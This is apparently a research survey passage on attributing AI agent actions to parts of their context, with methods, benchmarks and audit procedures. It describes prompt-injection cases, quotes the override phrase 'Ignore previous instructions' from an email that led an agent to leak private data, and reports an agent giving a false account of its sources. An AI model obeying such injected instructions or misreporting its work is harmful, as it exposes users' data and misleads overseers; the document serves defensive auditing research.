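For example, an agent making a payment might copy a four-digit account number from an invoice. Without the invoice, it would choose each digit at random. Each digit of the recorded number contributes 0.76 bits to the ARC-JSD score, for a total of 3.03, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions over complete numbers with and without the invoice is just under 1 bit. The excess arises because ARC-JSD treats having and not having the invoice as equally likely at every digit, even though the first correct digit already makes it much more likely that the agent has the invoice.

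A method that scores only the recorded response can also miss an effect. Suppose the email assistant forwards half of all messages and summarizes the other half, whatever an incoming email contains. The email changes only the recipient of forwarded messages, from a colleague to a stranger. ARC-JSD gives the email a score of zero if the recorded action was a summary and 1 bit if it was a forwarded message. The Jensen–Shannon divergence over whole actions is 0.5 bits whichever action was recorded, because the email changes the action half the time.

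Averaging the sum over sampled responses, as the estimator from Amini and colleagues does, corrects both problems for KL divergence but not, in general, for Jensen–Shannon divergence. An investigator adapting ARC-JSD to an agent should therefore use KL divergence, sample several actions, and take the baseline from realistic replacements.

### Gradient attribution

Gradient methods start with an output score s, usually the log-probability of a token or its logit (the number that the model converts into a probability). For a token with embedding e, the three methods introduced earlier give these scores:

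| Method | Score for a token |
|---|---|
| Saliency | Length of the derivative vector ∂s/∂e |
| Gradient × input | e · ∂s/∂e |
| Integrated gradients | (e − e′) · average of ∂s/∂e along a straight line from baseline e′ to e |

Saliency shows how strongly s would respond to a small change in the embedding, but not whether the token raised or lowered s. Gradient × input is signed and estimates how far s would fall if the embedding became zero, assuming the derivative stayed constant. Integrated gradients drops that assumption, and its scores add up to the difference in s between the input and the baseline, a property known as completeness. For a unit with several tokens, the investigator has to combine the token scores, for example by adding them.

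The baseline matters here as much as it does for information gain. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, lists zero embeddings, padding tokens, mask tokens, average embeddings and random text as possible baselines, and says the choice can dramatically change the scores. Another email may be a more natural baseline, but it would need the same number of tokens, and the points between the two emails would still be mixtures of embeddings that do not correspond to any text.

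All three methods require the model's weights. The time a backward pass takes depends on the setup. Liu and colleagues' Jacobian Scopes paper reports 0.027 seconds for the backward pass and 0.069 seconds for the forward pass on one short example. The timings for AT2 on HotpotQA suggest that a backward pass through an 8-billion-parameter model took roughly four times as long as a forward pass. In either case, one backward pass covers thousands of tokens, while leave-one-out needs a separate forward pass for each token.

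### Saturation

A derivative can be tiny for a unit that almost entirely determined the action. Suppose a unit raises the log-odds of an action, z, from −4 to 4. The probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Adding the unit raises the action's probability p from 0.018 to 0.982. The KL divergence from the distribution without the unit to the distribution with it is 5.56 bits, and the log-probability of the action rises by 5.77 bits. But the derivative of log p with respect to z is 1 − p, which is only 0.018 once the unit is in place, because p is already so close to 1 that a small change in z barely changes log p. The derivative of the log-odds, by contrast, is 1 everywhere.

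To compare the methods, let x rise from 0 to 1 as the unit appears, so that z = 8x − 4. The scores in bits are:

| Method | Target: log-probability | Target: log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.21 | 11.54 |
| Integrated gradients from x = 0 | 5.77 | 11.54 |
| Actual change | 5.77 | 11.54 |

Gradient × input misses more than 96% of the change in log-probability. Integrated gradients recovers all of it because the line from the baseline to the input passes through the region where the probability changes quickly. Using log-odds as the target also solves the problem, without extra passes.

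The problem is worst for actions the agent was nearly certain to take. It is minor for rare actions, because the derivative of an action's log-probability with respect to z is 0.99 when the action's probability is 0.01.

Using log-odds removes the flattening that occurs when the model converts scores into probabilities, but the network can also saturate internally. In the case of two documents with the same instruction, let x₁ and x₂ measure how fully each is present, and suppose the log-odds of forwarding are proportional to the smaller of 1 and x₁ + x₂. When both documents are fully present, slightly reducing either one doesn't change the log-odds, so both derivatives are zero. Integrated gradients from an empty context gives each document 3.6 bits, the same result as fitting a linear model to all the masks.

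This advantage does not always appear with real models. Liu and colleagues compared methods using token-removal tests, in which more negative scores are better. On word prediction with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient × input did better than integrated gradients, scoring −1.12 against −0.69. On a translation task with the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, integrated gradients scored −1.34, the best of all the methods tested. Liu and colleagues used 20 points along each line, and they suspect that a method's success depends partly on the model's architecture.

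### Contrastive targets

The derivative of a token's log-probability can reflect anything that affects the token, including features that make all similar tokens more likely. A contrastive target asks instead why the model preferred one token to another. The target is the difference between their logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

logit(a) − logit(b) = log [p(a) / p(b)]

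The other tokens cancel out, and the target does not flatten as p(a) approaches 1. However, the result depends on the choice of b. Compared with an ordinary email, the instructing email raises forwarding by 7.4 bits relative to summarizing, but by only 5.9 bits relative to asking the user.

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used contrastive targets to explain failures on four benchmarks. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have put the model back on a correct path. They then traced the difference between the two tokens' logits to the input with AttnLRP, a version of gradient × input with modified backward-pass rules.

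In one case, a user asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and the model was about to write a comma. Plain gradients gave the most weight to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while AttnLRP highlighted "not allowed" and "commas". Tan and colleagues also tested both methods on 60 failures, masking the highest-ranked tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP and 3.7 with plain gradients, which also failed to correct the error in 3.3% of cases.

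The main difficulty was finding a suitable pair of tokens. On GAIA2, a benchmark of agent tasks with contexts averaging about 12,000 tokens, only 17% of 300 failures had one. In 68% of the failures, the researchers could not identify an alternative that led back to a correct path. The exact choice of alternative mattered less. Across 12 cases, replacing the original alternative with another plausible one left an average of about 7.5 of the ten most influential tokens unchanged.

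Investigating the forwarded email is easier because the alternative doesn't need to be correct. The agent normally summarizes, so the investigator can compare the first tokens that distinguish calling the forwarding tool from writing a summary. But one pair of tokens covers only one decision. If the agent would have forwarded the message anyway and the email only changed the recipient, the investigator needs another pair at the address.

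### Combining derivatives with real deletions

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, use derivatives to estimate leave-one-out scores. They let each unit fade out gradually by reducing the attention that the model can pay to it, with w = 0 for a fully present unit and w = 1 for a deleted one. The output score after deletion is then the sum of a series:

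s(1) = s(0) + s′(0) + ½ s″(0) + …

A backward pass gives s′(0) for every unit at once. To estimate the later terms, the algorithm differentiates the gradient again along random directions, choosing weights so that interactions between different units cancel on average. It also deletes the units with the largest estimated errors and measures the effects directly.

The number of calls depends on the permitted error and doesn't have to grow with the number of units. Halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles the number of calls. Liaw and colleagues prove that no algorithm limited to the same kind of queries can do fundamentally better. But each call takes more compute than an ordinary pass because it calculates higher derivatives, so the method would help more with thousands of tokens than with 40 units.

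The guarantee requires the terms of the series to shrink quickly. Measurements on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model were consistent with this requirement, but the saturation example fails it when the target is log-probability. Deleting the unit lowers the log-probability by 5.77 bits, while the first derivative predicts a drop of 0.21 bits and the first two terms together predict 1.02. The series diverges for a change this large, so adding more terms eventually stops helping. With log-odds as the target, the first derivative alone gives the exact answer.

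For KL divergence, the first derivative is always zero at the actual input, as explained earlier. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) therefore measures the KL effect of internal features by removing them. For each token, *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds a score based on second derivatives to the KL divergence caused by masking the token, then multiplies the sum by a measure of how information flows through the model. The KL part is a realized gain with masking as the baseline. The combined score can't be interpreted in bits, because it depends on how much weight the user gives each part.

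Derivatives measure only direct effects. So do leave-one-out, ContextCite, AT2 and ARC-JSD when they reuse the agent's recorded steps. Measuring the total effect requires re-running the agent.

The table compares the standard form of each approach. The pass counts assume 40 units, available token probabilities, and actions that a single pass can score.

| | Information gain | Ablation | Gradient attribution |
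|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | How far did the unit's content move the action distribution from its average over the alternatives? | How much less likely is the recorded action without the unit? | How would the output score respond to a small change in the unit's representation? |
| Access needed | Token probabilities, or many samples | Token probabilities for a given text; attention weights for AT2; only outputs for AgentSHAP | The model's weights |
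| Number of passes | 401 with ten replacements per unit | 41 for leave-one-out; 32 or more for ContextCite | One forward and one backward; about 20 of each for integrated gradients |
| Two units with the same content | Near zero for both when scored one at a time | Near zero for both with leave-one-out; shared credit with ContextCite | Often near zero for both; shared credit with integrated gradients |
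| Typical failure | The replacements omit an alternative that matters | Deletion creates a context that the agent would never meet | Saturation hides a decisive unit |

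## Tests of attribution methods on agent trajectories

Most of the tests in the previous section used question answering, where the context is a set of passages and the output is a short answer. A few studies from 2026 used agents' logs instead, and measured how well ablation, gradients and a step-by-step log-probability score match labels that people and language models wrote. None of them included a score that averages over alternative contents, so there is still no direct evidence on how information gain compares with these methods.

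### Revealing the history one step at a time

Qian and colleagues work in two stages. They first reveal the log one component at a time and record how the log-probability of the agent's action changes:

gain of component i = log p(action | components 1 to i) − log p(action | components 1 to i − 1)

This is a log-probability gain measured against the history so far instead of an average over replacements. It depends on the order of the components, but the order of a log is not arbitrary. A document is scored before any plan based on it enters the context, so the plan cannot hide the document's influence the way it can in fixed-history replay. The drawback is that the model may have to score an action from step 12 immediately after step 3, when the agent would rarely take it.

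They then divide the highest-scoring components into sentences. They score each sentence by how much the action's probability falls when they remove it, and by how close the probability stays to its original value when they keep only that sentence. Using both measures makes sense because removing one sentence misses instructions that are repeated elsewhere, while keeping only one misses sentences that matter only in combination.

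Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight logs from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They wrote seven of the scenarios themselves and took the eighth from GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants. The unrequested refund described earlier is not among the eight. In four cases the agent behaves properly, for instance by adding up the costs in a procurement file. In the other four it does something undesirable, although nothing in the log looks like an error.

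One of these agents obeys an instruction in a retrieved email and leaks private information. The email contains "Ignore previous instructions", so it is easier to spot than the injected Slack protocol described earlier. Another agent is supposed to be frugal but recommends an expensive chair. The highest-scoring component is a message in which the user describes buying an expensive laptop against the agent's advice, and the highest-scoring sentence is about earning back $800 through freelance work on the laptop.

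Attribution can also expose a false explanation. An agent had to write a training manual based on a report that it could not find, and it claimed to have used "alternative sources". The user's request scored highest and already described the report's main findings, so the agent had probably based the manual on the request.

Other results are harder to interpret. The GAIA agent wrongly answered "Belarus" after its first search returned an article about Belarusian history. The search result scored highest, but sentences in which the agent said it did not know the country also scored fairly high. A high score means that a sentence made the answer more likely, perhaps only because it indicated that the answer would be a country. Qian and colleagues instead interpret the scores as showing that the agent's doubts failed to outweigh the search result.

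In two of the well-behaved cases, the top component was the agent's own text. In one, a fitness-coach agent recommended gentle exercises, and its earlier reply about the user's knee injury scored higher than the user's message reporting it. An investigator would have to re-run the agent from that message to find out how much of the influence began with the user.

To check the sentence scores, five people independently marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and Qian and colleagues kept only the sentences that all five had marked. Hit@k is the share of tests in which at least one of the k highest-scoring sentences was among them:

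| Method | Hit@1 | Hit@3 | Hit@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a sentence and keeping it alone | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.833 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| ContextCite | 0.833 | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.700 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The decimals are consistent with 18 tests for the first three methods and 10 for saliency. If that is right, the best method succeeded at Hit@1 in 17 tests and leave-one-out in 15, a difference that could easily be chance. Saliency ran out of memory on some of the longer cases, so its figures come from a smaller and probably easier set. All of the sentences came from components that the first stage had selected, so the table provides no evidence on whether that stage selects the right ones.

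### Recent causes and distant ones

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* tests the first stage on a much larger scale. It uses 1,351 logs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that exposes agents to injected instructions, and from two parts of Agent3Sigma, a security benchmark with longer conversations and real tools. In each log, the agent either completes its task, does something unsafe, or refuses a request. Each log is labeled with one earlier component as the primary cause.

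The table shows how often each method ranked that component first. The last two rows combine the published figures for the three kinds of behavior.

| | Logs | Step-by-step gain | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed task | 409 | 62% | 37% |
| Unsafe action | 531 | 34% | 54% |
| Refusal | 409 | 15% | 70% |
| All scored logs | 1,349 | 37% | 54% |
| Labeled cause immediately before the action | 511 | 45% | 92% |
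| Labeled cause further back | 838 | 32% | 30% |

Leave-one-out's clear overall lead over the step-by-step method comes entirely from logs in which the labeled cause immediately precedes the action. When the cause is further back, the two methods are about equally accurate, and both are usually wrong. Always naming the last component before the action would be right 38% of the time, slightly more often than the step-by-step method.

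Leave-one-out probably does badly on distant causes because, like fixed-history replay, it keeps later text in which the agent may have restated them. Results on the benchmark's other labels fit this explanation. For some unsafe actions, these labels mark which steps spread the attacker's influence and which carried out the action. On average, leave-one-out's top three components included 77% of the steps that carried out the action but only 23% of those that spread the influence, compared with 42% and 37% for the step-by-step method.

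The step-by-step method can instead give too much credit to the opening of a log, which makes almost any later response more likely by showing the model what kind of text to expect. This may explain why, on refusals, the method ranked the labeled component first only 15% of the time but usually ranked it second or third. Comparing each component with plausible replacements would remove much of this effect, because the replacements would show the model the same kind of text.

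The logs are also shorter than the title suggests, averaging between 7 and 22 components depending on the source and the behavior, whereas a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls. In 117 of the completed tasks, the only candidates were the system prompt and the user's instruction, and both methods were correct in all of them.

### Attribution for a specific audit question

A single action can have several explanations. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, give the example of an airline agent that cancels a reservation. The airline's policy and the user's confirmation explain why it called the cancellation tool, while an earlier message supplied the reservation number. They therefore make the auditor's question part of the input. Their benchmark, A3BENCH, has 1,396 questions about logs from customer-service simulations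 and AgentDojo. There are four kinds of question:

- which policy requirement governed the action
- where a value in a tool call came from
- how an earlier failure led to the action
- what led the agent to do something unsafe

Each question has one correct source, usually followed by several intermediate steps.

Their method uses a small open model in place of the one that acted:

1. Write an alternative to the recorded action that leaves out whatever the question asks about. For a question about a ZIP code, the alternative is to act without committing to that ZIP code.
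2. Show the model the history and ask which of the two actions the assistant should take next, A or B.
3. Subtract the alternative's logit from the recorded action's logit. Repeat with the labels swapped and average the two results.
4. Differentiate the average with respect to each token's embedding, and add up the absolute values of the derivatives.
5. Multiply each token's score by e^(s/τ), where s is the similarity between the token's embedding and the question's, and τ is a constant chosen on separate data.
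6. Add up the scores in each step of the log and divide by the square root of the number of tokens.

This procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The absolute values in its fourth step remove the sign, so the result does not show whether a trajectory step made the action more or less likely. The final score also cannot be interpreted as a number of bits.

Liu and colleagues compared the method with ContextCite, leave-one-out, and the step-by-step score from Qian and colleagues on 1,041 questions about GPT-4.1's actions. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank of the correct source, which is 1 if a method always ranks it first and 0.5 if it always ranks it second. The last four rows add the parts of the gradient method one at a time.

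| Method | Uses the question | Qwen3.5-2B | Granite 3.3-2B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | No | 0.537 | 0.493 | 0.496 |
| Leave-one-out | No | 0.564 | 0.448 | 0.460 |
| Step-by-step gain | No | 0.438 | 0.234 | 0.307 |
| Plain gradient, summed | No | 0.409 | 0.477 | 0.448 |
| With length correction | No | 0.370 | 0.551 | 0.572 |
| With contrast from the question | Yes | 0.501 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
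| With similarity to the question | Yes | 0.571 | 0.694 | 0.668 |

The complete method had the highest score with every model and was the fastest, at 2.1 to 2.8 seconds per question. ContextCite used 64 forward passes and took 10 to 16 seconds, while leave-one-out used about 41 and took 10 to 13 seconds. The step-by-step score also used about 41 passes but took only 6 to 7 seconds, presumably because it works with shorter pieces of the history.

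The time saving is convincing, but the accuracy comparison is less so because only the winning method was given the auditor's question. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the log and the action the same but replaced the question with a vague one, such as which step was the source of the action. The method's score fell from 0.671 to 0.510. When the question asked about tool-call values without specifying which value, the score fell from 0.515 to 0.228.

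Without the question, a plain gradient sum did not clearly beat ablation at finding the source. It scored 0.409 with Qwen, against 0.564 for leave-one-out, and it trailed ContextCite with all three models. Correcting for length put gradients ahead with Granite and SmolLM but made them worse with Qwen. With Qwen, even the complete gradient method ranked the correct source first less often than leave-one-out (38% against 45%). Gradients did better at ranking the intermediate steps, where even the plain sum beat every ablation method.

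A fairer test would use the same contrast for leave-one-out, removing each step and measuring the change in the difference between the two logits. This would take about 82 forward passes instead of 41. Liu and colleagues ran the rival methods only in their original form, so their results don't show whether the advantage comes from using gradients or from using the contrast.

The full system combines the rankings from all three small models. If the models agree on the source, which happened for 38% of questions, the system accepts that answer. Otherwise a 4-billion-parameter model chooses among the top candidates. The system found the correct source for 64.5% of the questions, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large models that read the log and answered directly. The 95% intervals overlap (61.2–67.8% and 57.3–63.6%), and stronger models are now available.

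The overall figure also averages over large differences between the kinds of question. The system scored 86% on policy questions, against 54% for Claude, but only 37% on questions about where a value came from, against 68% for Claude. On the 839 questions that reviewers had not flagged as having another plausible source, the system's lead shrinks to 70.4% against 67.9%. If the four kinds of question count equally, Claude leads by 66.4% to 65.0%.

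Liu and colleagues also applied the method to Who&When, a set of failed multi-agent runs with labels for the faulty step. On the runs from automatically designed systems, it found the exact step 23.8% of the time. That is 7.2 points better than the best existing method in their comparison, but only 4.8 points better than random guessing, which beat all the existing methods.

### What the labels measure

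Liu and colleagues analyze an error that shows how a label can differ from measured influence. A customer asked a retail agent to update an address by looking it up in past orders. At step 12, a tool returned an order with the ZIP code 77242. At step 17, the agent used that address to change a pending order, and at step 18 it entered the same address in the customer's account. The question was where the ZIP code first appeared, so the correct answer was step 12, but the method chose step 17.

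Step 17 is the wrong answer to the question, but it might be the step that influenced the agent, because the agent could have copied the ZIP code from the more recent step. Replacing the ZIP code in each step separately, and then in both, would show which one the model relied on. Nearly three quarters of the method's errors on such questions were later mentions of the correct information, so some of them may correctly identify what the model used.

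The comparison of scoring models also suggests that the benchmark mostly rewards recognizing relevant text. For a smaller set of logs, the researchers could compute gradients with Qwen3.5-9B, the model that had acted. Two Granite models agreed with its actions much less often but ranked the labeled sources better. If the labels recorded influence on Qwen3.5-9B, its own gradients should have had an advantage. This isn't proof, because gradients are imperfect. Liu and colleagues say that their traces describe the visible history and do not establish what caused the model's behavior.

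The labels in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* have a similar limitation. Language models did much of the annotation, and the paper acknowledges that some logs have other plausible explanations. In one log, the agent completes its task despite an injected instruction. The label lists the user's request as the cause and the injection as a distractor. But suppose the injection lowered the probability of the correct action from 0.99 to 0.60 and the agent took that action anyway. The injection would have a large realized gain, but a method that ranked it first would be marked wrong, even though it had detected a near miss.

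Labels like these are still useful for finding the rule behind an action or the origin of a value, but they can't show which method best measures influence.

Researchers can test attribution scores without labels by comparing them with measured effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate AT2 with the linear datamodeling score. They remove random sets of context units, predict the effect of each removal by adding up the removed units' scores, and compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects. This tests all the scores, not just the highest. However, because it measures effects by deletion, it favors methods that also use deletion. It also penalizes scores that correctly reflect overlap between units, since the effects of removing overlapping units do not add up.

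Another option is to plant the relevant text. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* adapts the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which researchers hide a relevant passage in a long irrelevant text. All seven saliency methods gave substantial credit to the irrelevant text, and the errors grew with the length of the input, so gradients may be unreliable for attribution on long logs. The test has a limitation, because researchers know where the planted passage is but not how strongly it affected the output.

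### A test with planted influences

A direct test of information gain needs context units whose influence is known in advance. One way to get them is to fine-tune an open model on artificial logs in which a detail, such as a color named in a tool output, determines how often the agent forwards a message. If blue and green are equally likely, the experimenter can choose the size of the influence:

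| Probability of forwarding after blue | After green | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

Because the probabilities are symmetric, the realized gain of each color equals the expected gain. Training will not reproduce the intended probabilities exactly, so the experimenter should measure them afterwards and use the measured values as the ground truth. If a log has several planted units, the experimenter can find the ground truth for each one by varying it while holding the others fixed.

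Some logs should contain the difficult cases from earlier sections, including two units that each suffice on their own, two that matter only together, and a document that affects the action only through the agent's plan. Another log could combine a forceful instruction that the model has learned to ignore with a dull detail that decides the action, such as the last digit of an invoice number. Someone labeling this log by eye would probably choose the instruction.

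The experimenter should fix a short list of actions and record the probability of each one every time the model runs. This often takes no extra computation. The models in *Jevidence* (2026) return a probability for each option without writing a response, but the paper's leave-one-out score uses only the change in the chosen option's probability. A KL divergence over all the options could be computed from the same runs. Some logs should include an unlikely action, such as asking the user after an email that usually leads to forwarding, because methods that score only the recorded action are most likely to give wrong results in those cases.

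All of the methods should have the same budget. For a log with 40 units, this could mean:

| Method | About 41 forward passes | About 401 forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 1 replacement per unit | 10 replacements per unit |
| Leave-one-out | Every unit once | Every unit, with ten kinds of deletion or filler |
| ContextCite | 40 masks | 400 masks |
| Integrated gradients | 20 points on the line | 200 points on the line |

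The last row assumes that a backward pass takes as long as a forward pass, which is often wrong. Matching the running time on the same hardware would be better. The smaller budget puts information gain at a disadvantage, because with one equally weighted replacement no realized gain can exceed 1 bit.

Scoring the methods against the units' true information gain would favor the method that estimates it, so the test also needs an outcome that an investigator would care about. The experimenter could replace each method's top-ranked unit with contents that none of the methods had used, re-run the agent and measure how far the probability of forwarding falls. Repeating this with deletion would show whether the best method depends on the type of intervention. Logs with no planted influence would show how often each method produces a false alarm. With about 1,000 logs, each success rate should be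 uncertain by about ±3 percentage points, as it was for A3BENCH.

A model trained to respond to colors may use its context in a simpler way than an ordinary agent does, so the experimenter should repeat the test on natural logs. The true effects are unknown for these logs, but the experimenter can estimate them well with an open model. Scoring 200 new replacements for each of 40 units takes 8,001 passes per log. At the speeds that Liu and colleagues measured for leave-one-out with their small models, this would take 30 to 45 minutes per log on one A100 processor, or two to three days for 100 logs. It would measure only direct effects. To measure total effects, the agent would have to generate its later steps again for each replacement, so the experimenter could test far fewer logs.

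## Using the scores in an audit

Until someone runs such a test, information gain is best treated as one source of evidence in an audit, alongside policies, permissions and interviews. Before deployment, the expected gain of each channel, such as incoming email or stored memory, shows which inputs can steer the agent's consequential actions. After an incident, auditors can rank the units that were in the context by their realized gain.

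### Screening channels before deployment

A designer can start by listing the actions that are harmful or hard to undo, such as sending data outside the company, and merging everything else into one category. The designer can then collect typical contents for each channel, add attacks that seem plausible, and compute the expected gain in several ordinary contexts.

Merging the harmless actions into one category corrects the earlier ranking error. When one email in a thousand contained an instruction to forward, the user's line about checking before acting had more than 45 times the expected gain of the email channel. If the only categories are "forward" and "anything else", the user's line scores zero because it does not affect forwarding. The email channel still scores 0.0034 bits and ranks first.

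Such a small number is still easy to overlook, so the designer should also report the largest change in the probability of a harmful action that any tested content produced. In the email example, an instruction in an email raises the probability of forwarding from 0.02 to 0.75, no matter how rare such emails are.

The designer might respond by requiring the user's approval before the assistant forwards anything to a new address. Because this check happens outside the model, the assistant may request forwarding as often as before. To measure the improvement, the designer would need to count completed forwardings instead of requested ones.

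### What the log has to contain

An investigator can only replace text that someone saved. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that reads customer records and sends an email, which the recipient reports the next day for disclosing private information. They argue that a defensible audit must establish what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who or what was responsible, and whether the record is trustworthy.

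Earlier events can change how an auditor judges an action. Suppose a policy check blocked the agent's first email, the agent rewrote it, and a person approved the second version. An auditor who sees only the final email cannot tell whether the agent was working around the check. If the log has no field for approvals, the auditor also cannot tell whether the agent broke a policy requiring approval, however many other events it contains. Nian and colleagues call such a policy undecidable from the record.

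Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of a record from no protection, through append-only logs and entries linked by cryptographic hashes, to digital signatures that an outsider can verify. Their tool, Aegis, checks each tool call before it runs and produces a signed record, adding a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls. But Aegis only partly records who delegated a task to whom, and they have not yet fully audited a deployed system.

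*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) proposes that auditors be able to rely on a certificate produced when the agent decides, not only on evidence assembled later. Information gain is another reason to record early, since the model may no longer be available by the time anyone investigates. If the provider returns token probabilities, the operator can save the probability of each consequential action with the log.

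The European Union's AI Act requires much less. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically, to help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation. It specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the time of each use and the input that led to a match, and does not mention prompts or sampling settings. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* adds that organizations using high-risk systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

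These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) starts them on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An ordinary email assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

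*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a technical log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is insufficient when people and AI systems share high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear roles, delegation or oversight.

### Investigating an incident

After an incident, the investigator can proceed in this order:

1. Preserve the evidence. Save the exact prompt at every step, including tool definitions and any summaries left by compaction, together with the model version, the harness version and the sampling settings. Copy any files or messages that the agent could have changed.
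2. Write down the question and the action categories before computing any scores. "Why did the assistant forward the message?" and "Where did it get the address?" can have different answers.
3. Screen every unit cheaply, for example with leave-one-out. Group near-identical passages and delete each group as a whole, since deleting one copy at a time would miss a repeated instruction.
4. Score the short list by replacement. Take alternative contents from comparable runs, weight them by how common they are, and compute both the realized gain and the log-probability gain of the recorded action.
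5. Re-run the agent if other steps separate a unit from the action and the environment allows it. A simulated inbox is enough for an email assistant. If re-running is impossible, the report should say that the scores cover only direct effects.
6. Test for redundant units by replacing the whole short list at once. If the action stays much more likely than usual, something outside the list is sustaining it.
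7. Report each score with its interval, its baseline and the noise floor.

The joint replacement in step 6 is worth doing even when one unit has a very high score, because other units may also have mattered.

### A sample report entry

The entry below covers the forwarded message. As before, the probabilities are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Why did the assistant forward the private message at step 14? |
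| Action categories | Summarize, forward, ask the user; fixed before scoring |
| Model | Same version as in the incident, temperature 1 |
| Context | 40 units from a complete log |
| Screening | Leave-one-out on all units and groups of similar passages; three units kept |
| Baseline | Average over ten equally weighted contents per unit, including the original |
| Samples | 100 actions per context, with fresh reasoning each time |
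| Noise floor | 0.04 bits for one unit; 0.09 bits for the highest of 40 |
| Joint replacement | Forwarding falls from 0.75 to 0.02, its usual rate |
| Re-running | Not needed; the assistant read the email at step 13 |

With the actual context, the assistant forwards the message 75% of the time. The scores are:

| Unit | Average probability of forwarding under the baseline | Log-probability gain (bits) | Realized gain (bits) |
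|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved email | 0.093 | 3.01 | 1.82 (95% interval 1.5–2.1) |
| User's request | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.03, below the noise floor |
| System prompt line about partners | 0.72 | 0.07 | Under 0.01, below the noise floor |

A suitable conclusion would be: "Forwarding was about eight times as likely with the retrieved email as it was, on average, with comparable emails. We found no measurable effect from the wording of the request or the system prompt. These results do not establish who was responsible."

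The interval includes only the chance variation in the sampled actions. Redrawing the replacements as well would usually widen it.

### Signs that the analysis has gone wrong

An auditor can check the replay by sampling repeatedly from the unchanged context and counting how often the recorded action recurs. In the example, it should recur about 75% of the time. If the action never appears in 100 samples, its probability is likely below 3%. In that case, the agent may have made an unlikely choice, or the replay may differ from the original run because a tool definition is missing or the provider has changed the model. He and colleagues observed occasional differences between runs even at temperature zero, mainly because providers may send requests to different model or hardware configurations.

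Audits are harder when the model that acted has been retired and investigators have to compute the scores with its successor. If the successor has learned to ignore instructions in emails, an email that prompted the recorded action would score close to zero, and an investigator might wrongly clear it. The warning sign is again that the successor rarely repeats the recorded action. The audit report should present such scores as evidence about the successor only.

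If the provider does not return token probabilities, the investigator has to count sampled actions, which reveals little about rare ones. Hidden reasoning is a separate problem, and it is easy to spot when the log includes a count of reasoning tokens but no reasoning text. Because the agent reasons afresh in each new sample, resampling can show how the email affects the agent in that context, averaged over different reasoning, but not which step of the original reasoning depended on the email.

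A proxy model can supply the missing probabilities, but different proxies may rank different units first. The investigator should then report all the rankings and treat each top unit as a lead. Agreement between proxies is more encouraging, and Liu and colleagues use it as a sign of confidence in the attribution system they tested on A3BENCH. However, similar models can share a mistake, so even when proxies agree, the investigator should check a few contexts with the model that acted.

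Influence can also be spread over so many passages that none stands out. Suppose 20 passages each raise the log-odds of forwarding by the same amount, and together they raise its probability from 0.02 to 0.75. Deleting any one of them lowers the probability only to 0.70. If forwarding and not forwarding are the only categories, each passage's realized gain over deletion is 0.009 bits, well below the noise floor. An auditor can recognize this pattern when each passage has a negligible score but deleting them all together has a large effect. Scoring the passages in groups by source, such as one website or one sender, may then identify where the influence came from.

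Some large scores are harmless. If the user explicitly asks the assistant to forward a message, that request should have a large gain, because a useful assistant does what its user asks. The investigator cannot tell this from an attack by the score alone, and has to check separately whether the source had the authority to request the action.

A severe action can have the opposite problem. If a document raises the probability of a data leak from 0.1% to 2%, its realized gain over the lower probability is only 0.06 bits, which would not stand out among 40 units. But over 10,000 runs, the expected number of leaks rises from 10 to 200. A high log-probability gain with a low realized gain is the warning sign of this problem, and when it appears, the report should give the probabilities themselves.

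### Testing tool calls while the agent runs

A simpler causal test can be fast enough to use before an action takes effect. AttriGuard, a defense against indirect prompt injection developed by He and colleagues, runs such a test on every proposed tool call. Another model rewrites emails, web pages and other outside content to keep the same facts but read less like instructions. The agent then proposes its next action again, using its original history with the rewritten content. If it proposes an equivalent tool call, AttriGuard allows the original one. Otherwise, AttriGuard blocks the call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

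This is fixed-history replay with one replacement and one sample, and it gives a yes or no instead of a score in bits. He et al. also define control potency, the KL divergence between the agent's tool-call distributions with the actual content and with content stripped of its steering effect. Control potency is a realized gain with a rewritten baseline. AttriGuard never computes it, because the defense has to work with commercial models that do not return the probabilities.

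AttriGuard was tested on AgentDojo with 92 user tasks and 882 attack cases, each in four styles. The table gives results for two of the models, with attack success averaged over the styles. The response times come from tests with one attack style.

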